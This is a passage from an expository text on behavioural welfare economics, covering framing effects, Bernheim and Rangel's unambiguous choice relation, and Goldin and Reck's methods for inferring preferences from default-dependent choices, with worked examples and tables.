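Armstrong compares three situations in which something shifts the price a person offers a vendor. In the first, she has just heard a random number. In the second, the vendor has insulted or complimented her. In the third, the insult or compliment and her response will be broadcast to the world. Experiments have established the effect of the random number, but Armstrong only expects that people would offer more after a compliment than after an insult. He calls the response to the number a bias and the response to the broadcast perfectly rational, and he places the response to the private insult or compliment somewhere in between.

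The offer could move by $5 in all three situations, so the behaviour itself does not explain these judgements. Armstrong argues that people understand themselves through stories in which a few complex emotions, such as shame, explain much of what they do. An insult, especially a public one, fits into such a story, but a random number doesn't, so people attribute its effect to error. He accepts that other people and cultures would tell different stories.

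The delegation test supports Armstrong on the number, since a friend who bought the item for her would not have heard it. The result is mixed for the private insult. Her money would still go to a man who had insulted her, but she would not be the one rewarding him. The test seems to contradict Armstrong on the broadcast. Viewers will judge her by how she responds, and if a friend did the buying, they would presumably judge the friend. Much of what makes her response reasonable therefore depends on her making the choice herself.

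Under Goldin and Reck's requirement, whether the broadcast counts as a frame depends on what the analyst thinks the buyer is buying. If she is buying only the item, the broadcast may leave her preference unchanged and so count as a frame. But if she is also buying a reputation, the broadcast has changed her options.

The buyer would probably disown the number's influence and defend her response to the broadcast. People might disagree about whether her reaction to the private insult was self-respect or pettiness, and an analyst has little basis for overruling either view. Even the number's influence is open to some argument. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that someone who greatly enjoyed anchoring on numbers could reasonably pay extra for the pleasure. The prices alone would not refute this explanation, and we reject it because we have a view of what people care about.

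Asking more people would not remove the problem. Armstrong considers training a program on a database of statements that people have labelled honest or misleading, but the labels are themselves human statements and may be biased too.

### Choosing now or in advance

At nine, Norma says she wants salad for lunch because it is healthier, but at noon she orders pizza. Describing the options as "pizza chosen by Norma at nine" and "pizza chosen by Norma at noon" would remove the conflict, but if a canteen manager decided for her, the option would be "pizza chosen by the manager", and none of her choices would be evidence about that. Bernheim and Rangel therefore treat the time of choice as an ancillary condition. Goldin and Reck also list it as a frame, which commits them to saying that she prefers the same lunch at nine and at noon.

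We can't tell from either classification which lunch that is. Some economists trust the earlier choice, because the pizza is not yet there to tempt her. Others could reply that people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them, and that they intellectualize too much when they plan. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice cannot settle which view is right.

Nor can the standard model of such reversals, in which a person at time *t* maximizes

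*u*ₜ + *β*(*δu*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …).

Here *u* is the benefit in each period, *δ* is ordinary discounting, and *β*, which is below 1, reduces the weight of all later benefits. Suppose pizza is worth 10 at lunch, and salad is worth 6 at lunch plus 6 in better health the next day. Let *δ* be 1 and *β* be ½. In the morning both meals are in the future, so pizza scores 5 and salad scores 6. At noon pizza scores 10 and salad scores 6 + 3, or 9. Economists often call the effect of *β* "present bias", which assumes that the morning choice is the right one. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that the equation also fits the opposite view, that the noon choice expresses what she really wants and the morning choice is distorted.

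Norma's own judgment doesn't help much either, because it may depend on when she gives it. In the morning she may call her lunchtime choices weak, and at noon she may call her morning plans joyless. If the analyst lets her decide whether to order in advance, she still has to make that decision at some particular time, and whatever distorts her choice of lunch may distort it too.

Bernheim and Taubinsky would set aside a choice only if there were evidence that the person had misunderstood her options. If Norma has forgotten at noon that salad is healthier, she has misunderstood them. If she remembers and wants pizza anyway, an analyst who calls this weakness of will is disagreeing with her aims. The weather raises the same difficulty. Several studies have found that it affects decisions with no immediate consequences, but Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective reason to say that people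 choose badly in the rain and well in the sun, or the reverse.

### Defaults and wordings as information

People may also follow a default because they read it as advice. An employee who knows little about pensions might assume that her employer enrols everyone because the plan suits most of the staff. Schwarz distinguishes between what we care about in itself and what indicates how to get it. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella because it indicates that the umbrella will keep you dry, although you may not care about rain in itself. Similarly, the employee cares about her retirement income and takes the default as a sign of how to secure it.

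A default that gives the chooser real information about her options is hard to classify. It meets Goldin and Reck's definition of a frame because it does not change which option is better for her, and it is part of the act of choosing. Yet following it may be sensible. Bernheim and Rangel offer one way to handle this. They define the menu partly by the objective information the chooser has about the available options, so this kind of default changes the menu as well as the frame.

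Whether the default gives her real information depends on how the employer picked it. A default based on a study of employees' finances is evidence about what suits them, while one picked by coin toss is not. This complicates experiments, because a randomly assigned default is worthless as advice even if participants still treat it as advice. An experimenter could tell half of them that a coin toss had picked the default. If it then had less influence on that half, some of its original effect probably came from people reading it as a recommendation. In the data-sharing example, the company profits when customers share, so a customer who takes opt-out as disinterested advice is mistaken about the company's motives.

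*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) counts recommending, endorsing and labelling a product as ways of framing it, and assumes that framing can raise a product's perceived utility. This is reasonable for a study of marketing. But a doctor's recommendation may be the best evidence a patient has, and a label that lists an allergen should change what some shoppers buy. An analyst who treated all recommendations, endorsements and labels as irrelevant influences would discard choices people made for good reasons.

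The wording of a choice raises the same problem. A patient may infer that a doctor who talks about survivors favours the treatment. In the disease problem, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Tversky and Kahneman took care to keep the stated information the same, but people also draw conclusions from what a speaker chooses to mention. To the extent that such inferences explain the effect, the participants were answering different questions and so did not contradict themselves.

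### Where the value judgement enters

The delegation test can settle cases like the car and the random number even when the analyst knows little about the chooser. But it identifies which features a planner can take into account, and he may have to ignore some that matter to the chooser. Goldin and Reck's requirement makes the analyst state her assumption about the preference but gives her no way to check it. Only the chooser's verdict directly addresses whether an influence ought to count, and it works best when the chooser would give the same verdict whenever and however the analyst asked.

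Better evidence about how people decide could help with part of this. A brain scan might one day show that the colour of the cup influenced the coffee drinker's choice. But *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) argues that activity in the brain's reward regions during a choice does not tell us whether the choice makes the person better off. To judge that, the analyst also needs a standard of what is good for the person, and has to defend it by argument. Researchers in machine learning have proved formally that more data on behaviour would not supply this standard either. Reasonable people disagree about Norma's pizza, though hardly anyone disagrees about random numbers. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will differ over which influences should not count, and claim only that their framework helps to locate the disagreement.

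## Conclusions that hold whichever choice was mistaken

Two analysts can agree that a default is a frame but disagree about which choices it distorted. One may trust the choices customers make under opt-in, and the other the choices they make under opt-out. Bernheim and Rangel devised a method that does not require the analysts to resolve this disagreement. It ranks one option above another only when no choice that counts as evidence favors the second option, and it leaves every other pair unranked.

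### The unambiguous choice relation

They describe a choice situation as a pair (*A*, *f*). The menu *A* contains the options open to the person, given the objective information she has about them, and *f* is the frame. The analyst then decides which situations should count as evidence about her welfare. Call this set *D*. It can include every situation that the analyst's theory of behaviour covers, or leave out some that the analyst has reason to distrust. Write *c*(*A*, *f*) for the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation, which usually has only one member. Then *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over *y*, written *x* P\* *y*, if

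*y* is not in *c*(*A*, *f*) for any (*A*, *f*) in *D* with both *x* and *y* on the menu.

In words, she never chooses *y* when she could have *x*.

Suppose an employee picks a pension fund after reading one of two brochures. Both give the same figures, but one emphasizes past gains and the other emphasizes past losses. Fund *x* holds shares, fund *y* holds bonds, and fund *z* holds a mixture and charges very high fees. She chooses as follows.

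| Funds on offer | After the "gains" brochure | After the "losses" brochure |
|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | *x* | *y* |
| *x* and *z* | *x* | *x* |
| *y* and *z* | *y* | *y* |
| *x*, *y* and *z* | *x* | *y* |

She never picks *z* when *x* or *y* is available, so *x* P\* *z* and *y* P\* *z*. She picks *x* over *y* after one brochure and *y* over *x* after the other, so P\* does not rank *x* against *y*. An employer who has been enrolling staff like her in *z* can therefore make them better off by switching them to either *x* or *y*, without knowing which brochure misled them. The choices give the employer no reason to move anyone from *x* to *y* or from *y* to *x*.

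Being unranked is different from being equally good. Suppose there is a fourth fund, identical to *x* except that it charges slightly more. She takes *x* over this fund after either brochure, so *x* is better. She takes either share fund over the bond fund after the "gains" brochure, and the bond fund over either share fund after the "losses" brochure, so the bond fund is unranked against both. If being unranked meant being equally good, the two share funds would be as good as each other, but *x* is better.

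When a person chooses consistently and frames do not affect her, P\* is the same as ordinary revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if frames do affect her, but she has a stable ranking within each frame and any menu can occur under any frame, then *x* P\* *y* holds exactly when *x* ranks above *y* under every frame. The analyst in effect treats each frame as a separate person and recommends only the changes that all of these people would welcome.

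### Why the ranking cannot cycle

A ranking that goes in a circle is no use for giving advice, because an analyst could move someone from *x* to *y* to *z* and back to *x* and call each step an improvement. P\* can't produce such a ranking. Suppose it ranked *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, and the person were offered all three. She couldn't choose *y* because *x* is available, *z* because *y* is, or *x* because *z* is. But she has to choose something, so the three comparisons can't all hold. The same argument works for a circle of any length.

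The proof assumes that she is always willing to choose something and that *D* includes every finite menu under at least one frame. Bernheim and Rangel show why the second assumption matters with the example of someone who picks *a* from {*a*, *b*}, *b* from {*b*, *c*} and *c* from {*a*, *c*}. If these three choices are the only evidence, P\* ranks *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. If the analyst then learns that she picks *a* when all three are on offer, P\* no longer ranks *c* above *a*, because she has chosen *a* while *c* was available. It still ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, but it does not rank *a* against *c*. An ordinary ranking would also put *a* above *c*. P\* does not always do so, but an analyst can still use it to find at least one option on any finite menu that no other option beats.

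Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, independently developed almost the same description of choice, but compared options only two at a time. In their version, *x* ranks above *y* if the person picks *x* from the menu {*x*, *y*} under every frame. This ranks at least as many pairs as P\*, since evidence from larger menus can only add conflicts. However, the ranking can be circular, as the three choices between *a*, *b* and *c* were. They therefore add two conditions. The first is that under each frame, the person chooses by one fixed ordering of the options. The second is that if she would pick *x* from each of two menus under some frame, possibly a different frame for each, there is also a frame under which she would pick *x* from the two menus combined. When both conditions hold, the ranking has no circles, and the options she would choose from a menu under at least one frame are exactly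 those that no other option on the menu ranks above.

They give an example that meets the first condition but not the second. A man likes *x* best, then *y*, then *z*. In a good mood he picks the best option available, and in a bad mood he picks the worst. When offered all three, he takes *x* or *z* but never *y*. But when offered only two, he takes *y* over *x* in a bad mood and *y* over *z* in a good mood. So no option beats *y*, and no ranking can explain why he never takes it when offered all three.

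Bernheim and Rangel accept that an option can be unbeaten even if the person never chooses it from the menu in question. In their example, someone takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes no jam when there are thirty. P\* allows that taking no jam may be best for him, since he chose that from the full range, but also that strawberry may be best, since he chose it over each alternative when the decision was easier.

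### The sharpest ranking that overrules no choice

A ranking overrules a choice if it places another available option above the one the person chose. P\* never overrules a choice in *D*. If she chose *y* while *x* was available, P\* cannot place *x* above *y*. A ranking that compared nothing would also never overrule a choice, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P\* makes every comparison a ranking can make without overruling a choice in *D*.

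Suppose a ranking places *x* above *y* but P\* does not. Then there must be some situation in *D* where *x* was available and the person was willing to choose *y*. The ranking implies that she could have done better there by choosing *x*, so it overrules her choice. An analyst who wants to rank more pairs than P\* does must therefore either overrule some of the choices in *D* or remove them from *D*.

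This limits what a reformer can claim. Suppose an employer wants to steer staff from bonds into shares for their own good. If *D* contains a choice of bonds over shares, P\* can't support the claim that shares are better. The employer must first argue that the choice should be excluded from *D*.

### What remains when framing effects are strong

Bernheim illustrates this approach with an example. Suppose someone will accept various prices between $3 and $5 for an object, depending on the frame, and the analyst has no reason to distrust any of the frames. Owning the object is then worth between $3 and $5 to her. Selling it to her for $2 makes her better off and selling it to her for $6 makes her worse off, but at $4 the evidence is inconclusive. If the range narrowed to between $3.95 and $4.05, the analyst could tell whether she would be better or worse off at almost any price. Bernheim and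 Rangel prove more generally that as the inconsistencies in a person's choices shrink, the conclusions of their approach get closer to those of standard economics. An analyst can therefore ignore small framing effects without going far wrong.

P\* is less informative when irrelevant influences have large effects. If an arbitrary number could move one student's offers for a keyboard from $16 to $56, as far apart as the group averages in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, we could not use P\* to determine whether selling it to her for $30 would benefit her. In the data-sharing example, P\* leaves sharing and privacy unranked for at least a quarter of the customers, and these are the people a change of default would affect.

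Sometimes the choices support no such conclusion. Salant and Rubinstein imagine a shopper who gives each product a weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements she has seen for it, and buys the product with the highest score. A product with a weight of 10 and one advertisement scores 10, so it loses to a product with a weight of 2 and six advertisements, which scores 12. With enough advertising she will buy anything, so no product unambiguously beats any other. Yet the weights differ a great deal, and an analyst who knew her rule could recover them.

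In another of their examples, the comparisons that remain are hard to interpret. A shopper notices products in a fixed order and picks the best of the first few, and how many she considers depends on how much attention she has to spare. One product then beats another only if she both likes it more and notices it earlier, because she takes the first one she notices if she considers only one, and the one she likes more if she considers both. Liking and noticing count equally in this relation, so a product she always notices last beats nothing, however much she likes it. Salant and Rubinstein conclude that economists still need to study how people choose, even when a tidy ranking fits the choices. They also object to reading such a ranking as a measure of well-being, which they consider independent of choice in principle.

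### Setting suspect choices aside

Removing situations from *D* can only add comparisons to P\*, because it takes away potential conflicts. If the fees in the "gains" brochure turned out to be misprinted, the analyst could drop the choices that followed it, and the bond fund would then rank above the share fund. On this view, much of the argument among behavioural economists about people's "true preferences" is about which situations to drop. Bernheim and Rangel discuss several rules for doing so.

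Bernheim and Rangel favour dropping a choice if the person misperceived her options. American visitors to Britain are often injured or killed because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. They misperceive their options, so stepping out doesn't show that they want to be run over. The analyst therefore sets those crossings aside and relies on occasions when the visitors were paying attention to the traffic. Bernheim and Rangel accordingly define a mistake as a choice that was made in a suspect situation and conflicts with choices made in other situations.

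Evidence for excluding a choice can come from outside the choices themselves. Suppose a man picks *x* when someone describes the options aloud, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that he is blind, the choice of *x* is the better guide to what he values. A brain scan showing damage to his visual system would support the same conclusion, and in many cases a simple test of what the person knew would be enough. When such evidence is missing but a situation seems likely to confuse people, Bernheim and Rangel would label it provisionally suspect and check whether leaving it out changes the conclusions.

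Bernheim restated the method in 2016 as two separate steps. The analyst first decides which choices deserve deference, then applies P\* to those choices. Bernheim bases the first step on a distinction between direct judgements, about things a person wants for their own sake, and indirect ones, about how to get them. For example, Norma once looked into a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She now misremembers the pears as bananas, and picks the yellow box because she likes bananas more than apples. Since she likes apples more than pears, her indirect judgement about the boxes is faulty, but nothing is wrong with her direct judgement about fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has discredited many indirect judgements but no direct ones.

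The restatement also changes the justification for the method. If the aim were to recover one set of true preferences, the analyst would have to keep dropping choices until the rest were consistent, even without good evidence against the choices dropped. Because P\* allows for conflicting choices, the analyst can drop only those that there is good evidence against. Bernheim thinks some conflicts will remain because the occasion affects how people weigh one thing against another.

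Even the rule about misperception has limits. It may leave conflicts between choices that people understood, such as Norma's choice of salad in the morning and pizza at noon. Analysts usually can't work out what a confused person believed the options to be, so they have to discard the choice rather than reinterpret it. For young children and people with severe dementia, nearly every choice is suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would instead use the choices of similar people whose thinking is sound, and they acknowledge that this is paternalism.

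Bernheim and Rangel have stronger reservations about three other rules. One is to keep the choices that form a coherent pattern and drop isolated exceptions. But any behaviour is coherent if the analyst looks at a small enough piece of it, since a single choice always agrees with itself. Norma's morning choices and her noon choices may each be coherent, so coherence doesn't settle what she should have for lunch. The rule is more useful in some special cases, such as that of a person with present bias who spreads her spending over a lifetime. Here they keep only decisions that settle the whole plan at once and drop those made step by step. With a standard budget, the best plan is then the one she would have chosen at the start. But this result partly reflects missing evidence, since nobody can choose in old age how much to have spent when young.

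Another rule is to trust simple decisions, such as those between two options, because people are more likely to understand them. But the person who picked *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* made three simple decisions, and an analyst who relied on them alone would get a circular ranking. The person's choice from the full menu broke the circle, but this rule discards that choice.

The last approach is to follow what the person does most of the time. The result depends on how the analyst counts. Norma would choose salad at almost every moment before lunch, so counting moments favours salad. But if she normally orders just before eating, counting actual orders favours pizza. The analyst could also inflate either total by inventing endless small variations of the situation. Even an agreed count might mislead, because a person may choose better on rare occasions. For example, someone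 who usually misunderstands a set of options, and grasps them only when they are laid out in a particular way, probably chooses best on those few occasions.

### Choices about choices

Asking Norma which of her choices she wants the analyst to follow would not settle which one was mistaken. She would have to answer before noon, when she favours salad anyway, so her answer would be just another choice made in advance.

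Bernheim and Rangel argue that the difficulty is general. Suppose the analyst asks the employee which brochure she would like to have read before choosing a fund. Her answer is another choice, made under its own frame. Adding it to *D* cannot create a new comparison and may destroy an existing one. Her answer helps only if the analyst also discards the choices made after reading the brochure she rejected, which assumes that her choice of brochure deserves more weight than her choice of fund.

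The analyst could also ask her whether she wants her choice of brochure to override her choice of fund. But her answer would be another choice that needs the same defence, and so would her answer to every further question. Her answers might also conflict, since she could reverse herself at every level or prefer brochure A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### When every choice agrees and is still wrong

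P\* deals with conflict between choices, so it can't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. Dalton and Ghosal (2011) illustrate this in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* with a man deciding whether to drink. Drinking gives him 1 unit of benefit, and being drunk does him 2 units of harm. If he drinks, he ends up drunk and his total is −1. If he abstains, he ends up sober and his total is 0. But he decides as if his state will stay the same whatever he does. When he is sober, drinking seems to give him 1 and abstaining 0. When he is drunk, drinking seems to give him −1 and abstaining −2. He drinks in both cases, so P\* ranks drinking above abstaining, although abstaining is better for him.

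Dalton and Ghosal trace the problem to Bernheim and Rangel's decision to treat states of mind as irrelevant to welfare. In *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, they argue that frames can matter for welfare even though the chooser takes them as given. They are clearly right that being drunk matters to the man in this example. But many analysts would say that drunkenness therefore belongs in the description of the outcome and is not a frame. Redescribing it this way does not solve the problem for P\*, because the man still drinks every time.

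The rule about misperception is a partial reply. If evidence other than his choices indicates that the drinker overlooks how drinking affects his state, the analyst can set those choices aside. The analyst then needs something to replace them, such as the drinker's decision to turn down an invitation to a bar a week in advance. Without such a choice, the analyst would have to rely on proxies or on a theory of the drinker's welfare.

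Dalton and Ghosal propose a way to detect some consistent mistakes using choices alone. In their example, a man chooses between a restaurant where nobody may smoke and one that admits only smokers, and on another occasion he eats in a restaurant that allows both. If he picks the non-smoking restaurant but smokes in the mixed one, then on at least one occasion he did not take full account of the consequences. In their model, this means one of the two choices is bad for him, but the test does not show which. The test also requires the options to be the same each time, but a man who likes to smoke may still prefer to eat in a room free of other people's smoke.

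### Weighing the frames against each other

A policy maker often has to act even when P\* leaves the options unranked. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggest treating this as a decision under uncertainty. They assume that the person does have a true preference, that she chooses consistently within each frame, and that her choices under one of the frames reveal what she truly prefers. The planner doesn't know which frame that is. If *x* ranks at least as high as *y* under every frame, the planner should still treat *x* as at least as good. Where the frames disagree, the planner gives each frame *f* a weight *p*(*f*), with the weights adding up to 1, and scores each option by

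*W*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*f*) *u*(*x*, *f*),

where *u*(*x*, *f*) is how good *x* is for her if *f* is the frame that reveals her true preference. The weights can be probabilities, or they can express a philosophical judgement about how seriously to take each view of her welfare.

One of Naik and Reck's applications is the choice of a default, simplified here with invented figures. An employee behaves as if leaving the default pension plan cost her $200. That figure may reflect real time and worry, or mere inertia that she would be better off without. Her employer does not know which of many plans suits her best. It could enrol her in a middling plan worth $100 less to her than her best one, and she would stay in it. Or it could make the default so bad that she is certain to leave it and pick her best plan. The table shows how much worse off each policy leaves her than if she had her best plan without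 any effort.

| Policy | If the $200 cost is real | If it is only inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Middling default | −$100 | −$100 |
| Very bad default | −$200 | $0 |

The middling default is better on one view and worse on the other, so a unanimity rule cannot rank the two defaults. Let *p* be the weight on the view that the cost is real. The middling default scores −100 and the very bad default scores −200*p*, so the middling default is better when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.3, the very bad default is better, since it scores −60 and the middling default scores −100.

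When the employer has no basis for picking a single weight, Naik and Reck borrow a rule from the theory of ambiguity, which concerns decisions with unknown probabilities. The planner considers every weight that seems reasonable and picks the policy whose worst possible score is highest. If any *p* between 0.3 and 0.7 seems reasonable, the very bad default could score as low as −140, so the employer should choose the middling one. If the range runs only from 0.1 to 0.4, the very bad default's worst score is −80, and the employer should choose it instead. Even when the weight is known, caution can affect the choice. At *p* = 0.5 the two policies score the same, but a planner who dislikes gambling with someone else's welfare would choose the middling default, because its value does not depend on who is right about the cost.

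In their version of the problem, a person loses more the further her plan is from her ideal, and the planner knows only the average ideal and the spread around it. The best default is either the average ideal or the most extreme default possible, depending on how much weight the opt-out cost deserves. The extreme default can be best if that cost is mostly inertia, but a planner who is unsure enough about the weight should prefer the average. When the planner knows the person's ideal exactly, setting the default there is best on either view of the opt-out cost.

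This method gives answers where P\* gives none, but it requires two further judgements. One is that a dollar's worth of welfare under one frame is comparable with a dollar's worth under another. A person's choices cannot establish this, because they show only how she ranks the options within each frame. In the pension example the comparison seems reasonable, since the two views differ only over the $200 and give the same welfare whenever she stays with the default. It is harder to defend when the frame changes what she seems to care about.

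The other judgement is the choice of weights. Two employers who agreed on every figure in the table but set *p* at 0.3 and 0.7 would choose opposite defaults. Bernheim would object that there may be no true preference for the weights to describe. Naik and Reck reply that assuming such a preference exists, even if nobody may ever be able to identify it, at least makes clear what people disagree about. They accept that all known methods of estimating the weights rely on value judgements that no data can test.

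## Learning from people whose choices do not change

To use the unambiguous choice relation, an analyst has to know what a person would choose under each frame. But companies, employers and governments usually see each person choose only once, under one frame. Goldin and Reck show that such data can still reveal what some people prefer. If a customer shares her data when the default is privacy, the default cannot explain her choice. By counting choices made against the default, an analyst can estimate how many people are *consistent choosers*, who would choose the same option under either frame, and what those people prefer. The analyst needs further assumptions to learn anything precise about everyone else.

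### The four assumptions

Let *D* be the frame a customer faces, with 0 for opt-in and 1 for opt-out. As in the original data-sharing example, *Y*(0) and *Y*(1) are her choices under opt-in and opt-out, with 1 for sharing, and *Y*\* is the outcome she prefers. Let *C* be 1 if *Y*(0) = *Y*(1), and 0 otherwise. The company never observes *C*. Goldin and Reck assume the following.

- *Frame separability*: the frame does not change which option a person prefers, so *Y*\* does not depend on *D*.
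- *Frame exogeneity*: the frame a person faces is unrelated to how she would choose, so the pair *Y*(0), *Y*(1) is independent of *D*. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *The consistency principle*: a person who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option. If *C* = 1, then *Y*(0) = *Y*(1) = *Y*\*.
- *Frame monotonicity*: the frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction, so *Y*(1) ≥ *Y*(0) for every person. No customer shares under opt-in but refuses under opt-out.

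The consistency principle keeps the usual assumption that choices match preferences, except for people whose choices depend on the frame.

All the assumptions about behaviour hold if each customer either considers both options and picks the one she prefers, or keeps the default without considering either. A customer who shares under opt-in must then have considered both options and preferred sharing. She would also share under opt-out, whether or not she considered the options.

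### Counting choices against the default

Under opt-in, 40% of customers share. By frame monotonicity, each of them would also share under opt-out, so they are consistent choosers who prefer sharing. Under opt-out, 35% refuse to share. Each of them would also refuse under opt-in, so they are consistent choosers who prefer privacy. Because the company assigned the policies at random, both percentages apply to its customers as a whole, even though each was measured in a different group.

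| Type of customer | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, prefers sharing | Shares | Shares | 40% |
| Consistent, prefers privacy | Refuses | Refuses | 35% |
| Follows the default | Refuses | Shares | 25% |

So 75% of customers are consistent choosers, and 40/75, or 53%, of those prefer sharing. In general, if a share *S*₀ of people choose an option when the frame pushes against it and *S*₁ choose it when the frame pushes towards it, then

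share who are consistent = *S*₀ + 1 − *S*₁

share of these who prefer the option = *S*₀ / (*S*₀ + 1 − *S*₁).

The company still cannot classify every customer as consistent or inconsistent. A customer who shared under opt-in is consistent, but one who shared under opt-out may have wanted to share or may have ignored the question.

The estimate is less precise when few people are consistent. Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018) gives a formula for the estimate's sampling error. With 1,000 customers under each policy, the 53% estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If only 10% of customers were consistent, with the same split between sharing and privacy, the margin would be about ten points.

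For some purposes, only the consistent choosers may matter. Suppose a referendum needs a two-thirds majority, and 20% of voters say yes under one wording of the question and no under another. Among the other 80%, support is 70%. If officials print each wording on half the ballots, the measure gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%, and narrowly fails. Randomizing the wording pulls the result towards an even split, and Goldin and Reck suggest that counting only the consistent voters may be better in such cases. An analyst who thinks that people swayed by a wording have no real preference could also consider only the consistent choosers.

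### What the default followers might prefer

An analyst who wants to know what all the customers prefer has to consider the 25% who follow the default. If a fraction *s* of them prefer sharing, the share of all customers who prefer sharing is

40% + *s* × 25%.

Since *s* can be anything from 0 to 1, the proportion of customers who prefer sharing lies between 40% and 65%, the sharing rates under the two policies. The four assumptions therefore do not determine whether most customers prefer sharing, but they do rule out proportions such as 30% or 70%.

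The range is much wider without frame monotonicity. Some customers may resist whatever the company seems to want, sharing under opt-in and refusing under opt-out. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. If a fraction *a* of all customers are defiers, both the 40% who share under opt-in and the 35% who refuse under opt-out include them. Consistent customers who prefer sharing are then only 40% − *a* of all customers, and those who prefer privacy are only 35% − *a*.

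The largest possible value of *a* is 35%. In that case, only 5% of customers are consistent, and all of them prefer sharing. The other 95% could prefer either option, so anywhere from 5% to 100% of customers could prefer sharing. The estimate for the consistent choosers is more robust, because removing equal numbers of defiers from both sides increases the larger side's majority. At least 53% of the consistent choosers prefer sharing, however many defiers there are.

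Defiers make it possible for most people to prefer an option that most people reject under both frames. Suppose 30% of customers share under opt-in and 40% under opt-out. Perhaps the 30% are all defiers, the 40% all follow the default, and the remaining 30% always refuse. If the defiers and the default followers all prefer sharing, then 70% of customers prefer it. Most customers still refuse under either policy, because different people make the mistake each time. An analyst who saw majorities for privacy under both policies would conclude that most customers preferred privacy. This example requires many defiers, which is hard to believe for a default but may be easier to believe for an advertisement that attracts some people and annoys others.

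### The people a default actually moves

Policy makers often need to know about the people whose choices the method leaves unexplained. *Which Way To Nudge?* (Goldin, 2015) describes a sandwich shop that offers each customer a free apple or orange but has room for only one basket near the till. If the shop puts the apples there, 80% of customers take an apple, but only 40% do if it puts the oranges there. The owner wants to make his customers as well off as possible.

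Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized the deliberate use of such influences, proposed choosing the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. Only 20% of customers pass over apples near the till to get an orange, while 40% pass over oranges there to get an apple, so this rule would put the apples near the till. But the people who opt out are consistent choosers, who get the fruit they want either way. The arrangement affects only the other 40%, who take whichever fruit is in front of them. If they all prefer oranges, the rule makes all of them worse off.

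Sunstein and Thaler also suggested following the majority when it chooses the same option under both frames. Goldin shows that this rule has the same flaw. If 80% took apples with the apples in front and 60% did so with the oranges in front, most people would choose apples both times, but the 20% who switched might still all prefer oranges. Including defiers doesn't fix either rule, because they opt out under both arrangements and so cancel out of the comparison between the two.

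Consistent choosers matter more when opting out is hard. If leaving a pension plan takes a day of paperwork, a default that suits the consistent employees saves many of them that day. When opting out is easy, as it is for a basket of fruit, the shop should care mainly about the customers it can influence.

### Why the consistent may be different

The easiest way to fill the gap is to assume that the default followers have the same preferences as everyone else. The 53% would then apply to all customers. Goldin and Reck think this assumption will often fail, and give two reasons.

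Some people may be more attentive, perhaps because of their education or experience, and those same characteristics may affect what they want. Or people may pay attention only when they have enough at stake. Suppose half of the customers prefer privacy and value it at $20, while the other half prefer sharing but value it at only $1. Changing the setting takes $5 worth of effort. Those who prefer privacy always get it, and those who prefer sharing never bother to change the setting. Nobody shares under opt-in and half share under opt-out, so the formula gives 0/(0 + 0.5) = 0. This is correct for consistent choosers, none of whom prefer sharing, but half of all customers do.

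The size of the error depends on how preference and consistency vary together:

share of everyone who prefers the option = share of consistent choosers who do − cov(*Y*\*, *C*)/E[*C*],

where E[*C*] is the share of people who are consistent. In the example the covariance is −0.25 and E[*C*] is 0.5, so the correction adds 50 percentage points. A company that trained an AI system only on raters who answered consistently would run into the same problem of selection.

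Beliefs also matter if people have to look at their options to learn what they prefer. Suppose a customer would like sharing but expects to dislike it. Under opt-out, she is worried enough to read the terms, finds that she approves, and leaves the box ticked. Under opt-in, she sees no reason to read them and does not share. She counts as inconsistent, although her choice under opt-out was well informed. The company cannot tell her apart from someone who accepts every default without reading.

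### Matching people on observed traits

If the analyst can observe people's traits, she can use Goldin and Reck's matching method, which assumes that preference and consistency are unrelated *among people with the same observed traits*. She groups people by these traits, estimates what the consistent choosers in each group prefer, and applies that estimate to the whole group. She then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its size.

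Suppose half of the customers have a degree. The invented figures below average out to the original 40% and 65%.

| | Share under opt-in | Share under opt-out | Consistent | Consistent choosers who prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 36% | 46% | 90% | 40% |
| No degree | 44% | 84% | 60% | 73% |

Averaging the last column gives an estimate that 57% of all customers prefer sharing, compared with 53% of the consistent choosers. The figure for consistent choosers is lower because graduates, who are less keen on sharing, are overrepresented among them. Four-fifths of the default followers have no degree, so an estimated 67% of them prefer sharing.

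Matching on education works if education accounts for the whole connection between paying attention and wanting privacy, but not if the graduates with the most to lose from sharing are also the ones who check the settings. Matching on more traits may help, but if people pay attention because of how much they personally have at stake, the analyst would need traits that capture those stakes.

### Making it easier to choose well

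The other remedy is to change how many people choose consistently and see what those who become consistent prefer. Goldin and Reck call anything that changes this number a *decision quality instrument*. The company might give some customers a simpler form, or an experimenter might give some participants more time. An experimenter could also make people less consistent by having them memorize a ten-digit number before they choose.

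The change must not affect which option anyone prefers or make some people more consistent and others less so. The analyst must also assign both the change and the frame independently of how people would choose. She can partly check that the change doesn't affect preferences by making the same change in a setting with no framing effect. If choices shift there, the change is probably affecting more than people's susceptibility to the frame.

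In Goldin and Reck's example, 40% of customers who see the ordinary form share under opt-in and 65% share under opt-out. With the simpler form, the rates are 45% and 50%.

| | Ordinary form | Simpler form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, prefers sharing | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
| Consistent, prefers privacy | 35% | 50% | +15 points |
| All consistent choosers | 75% | 95% | +20 points |

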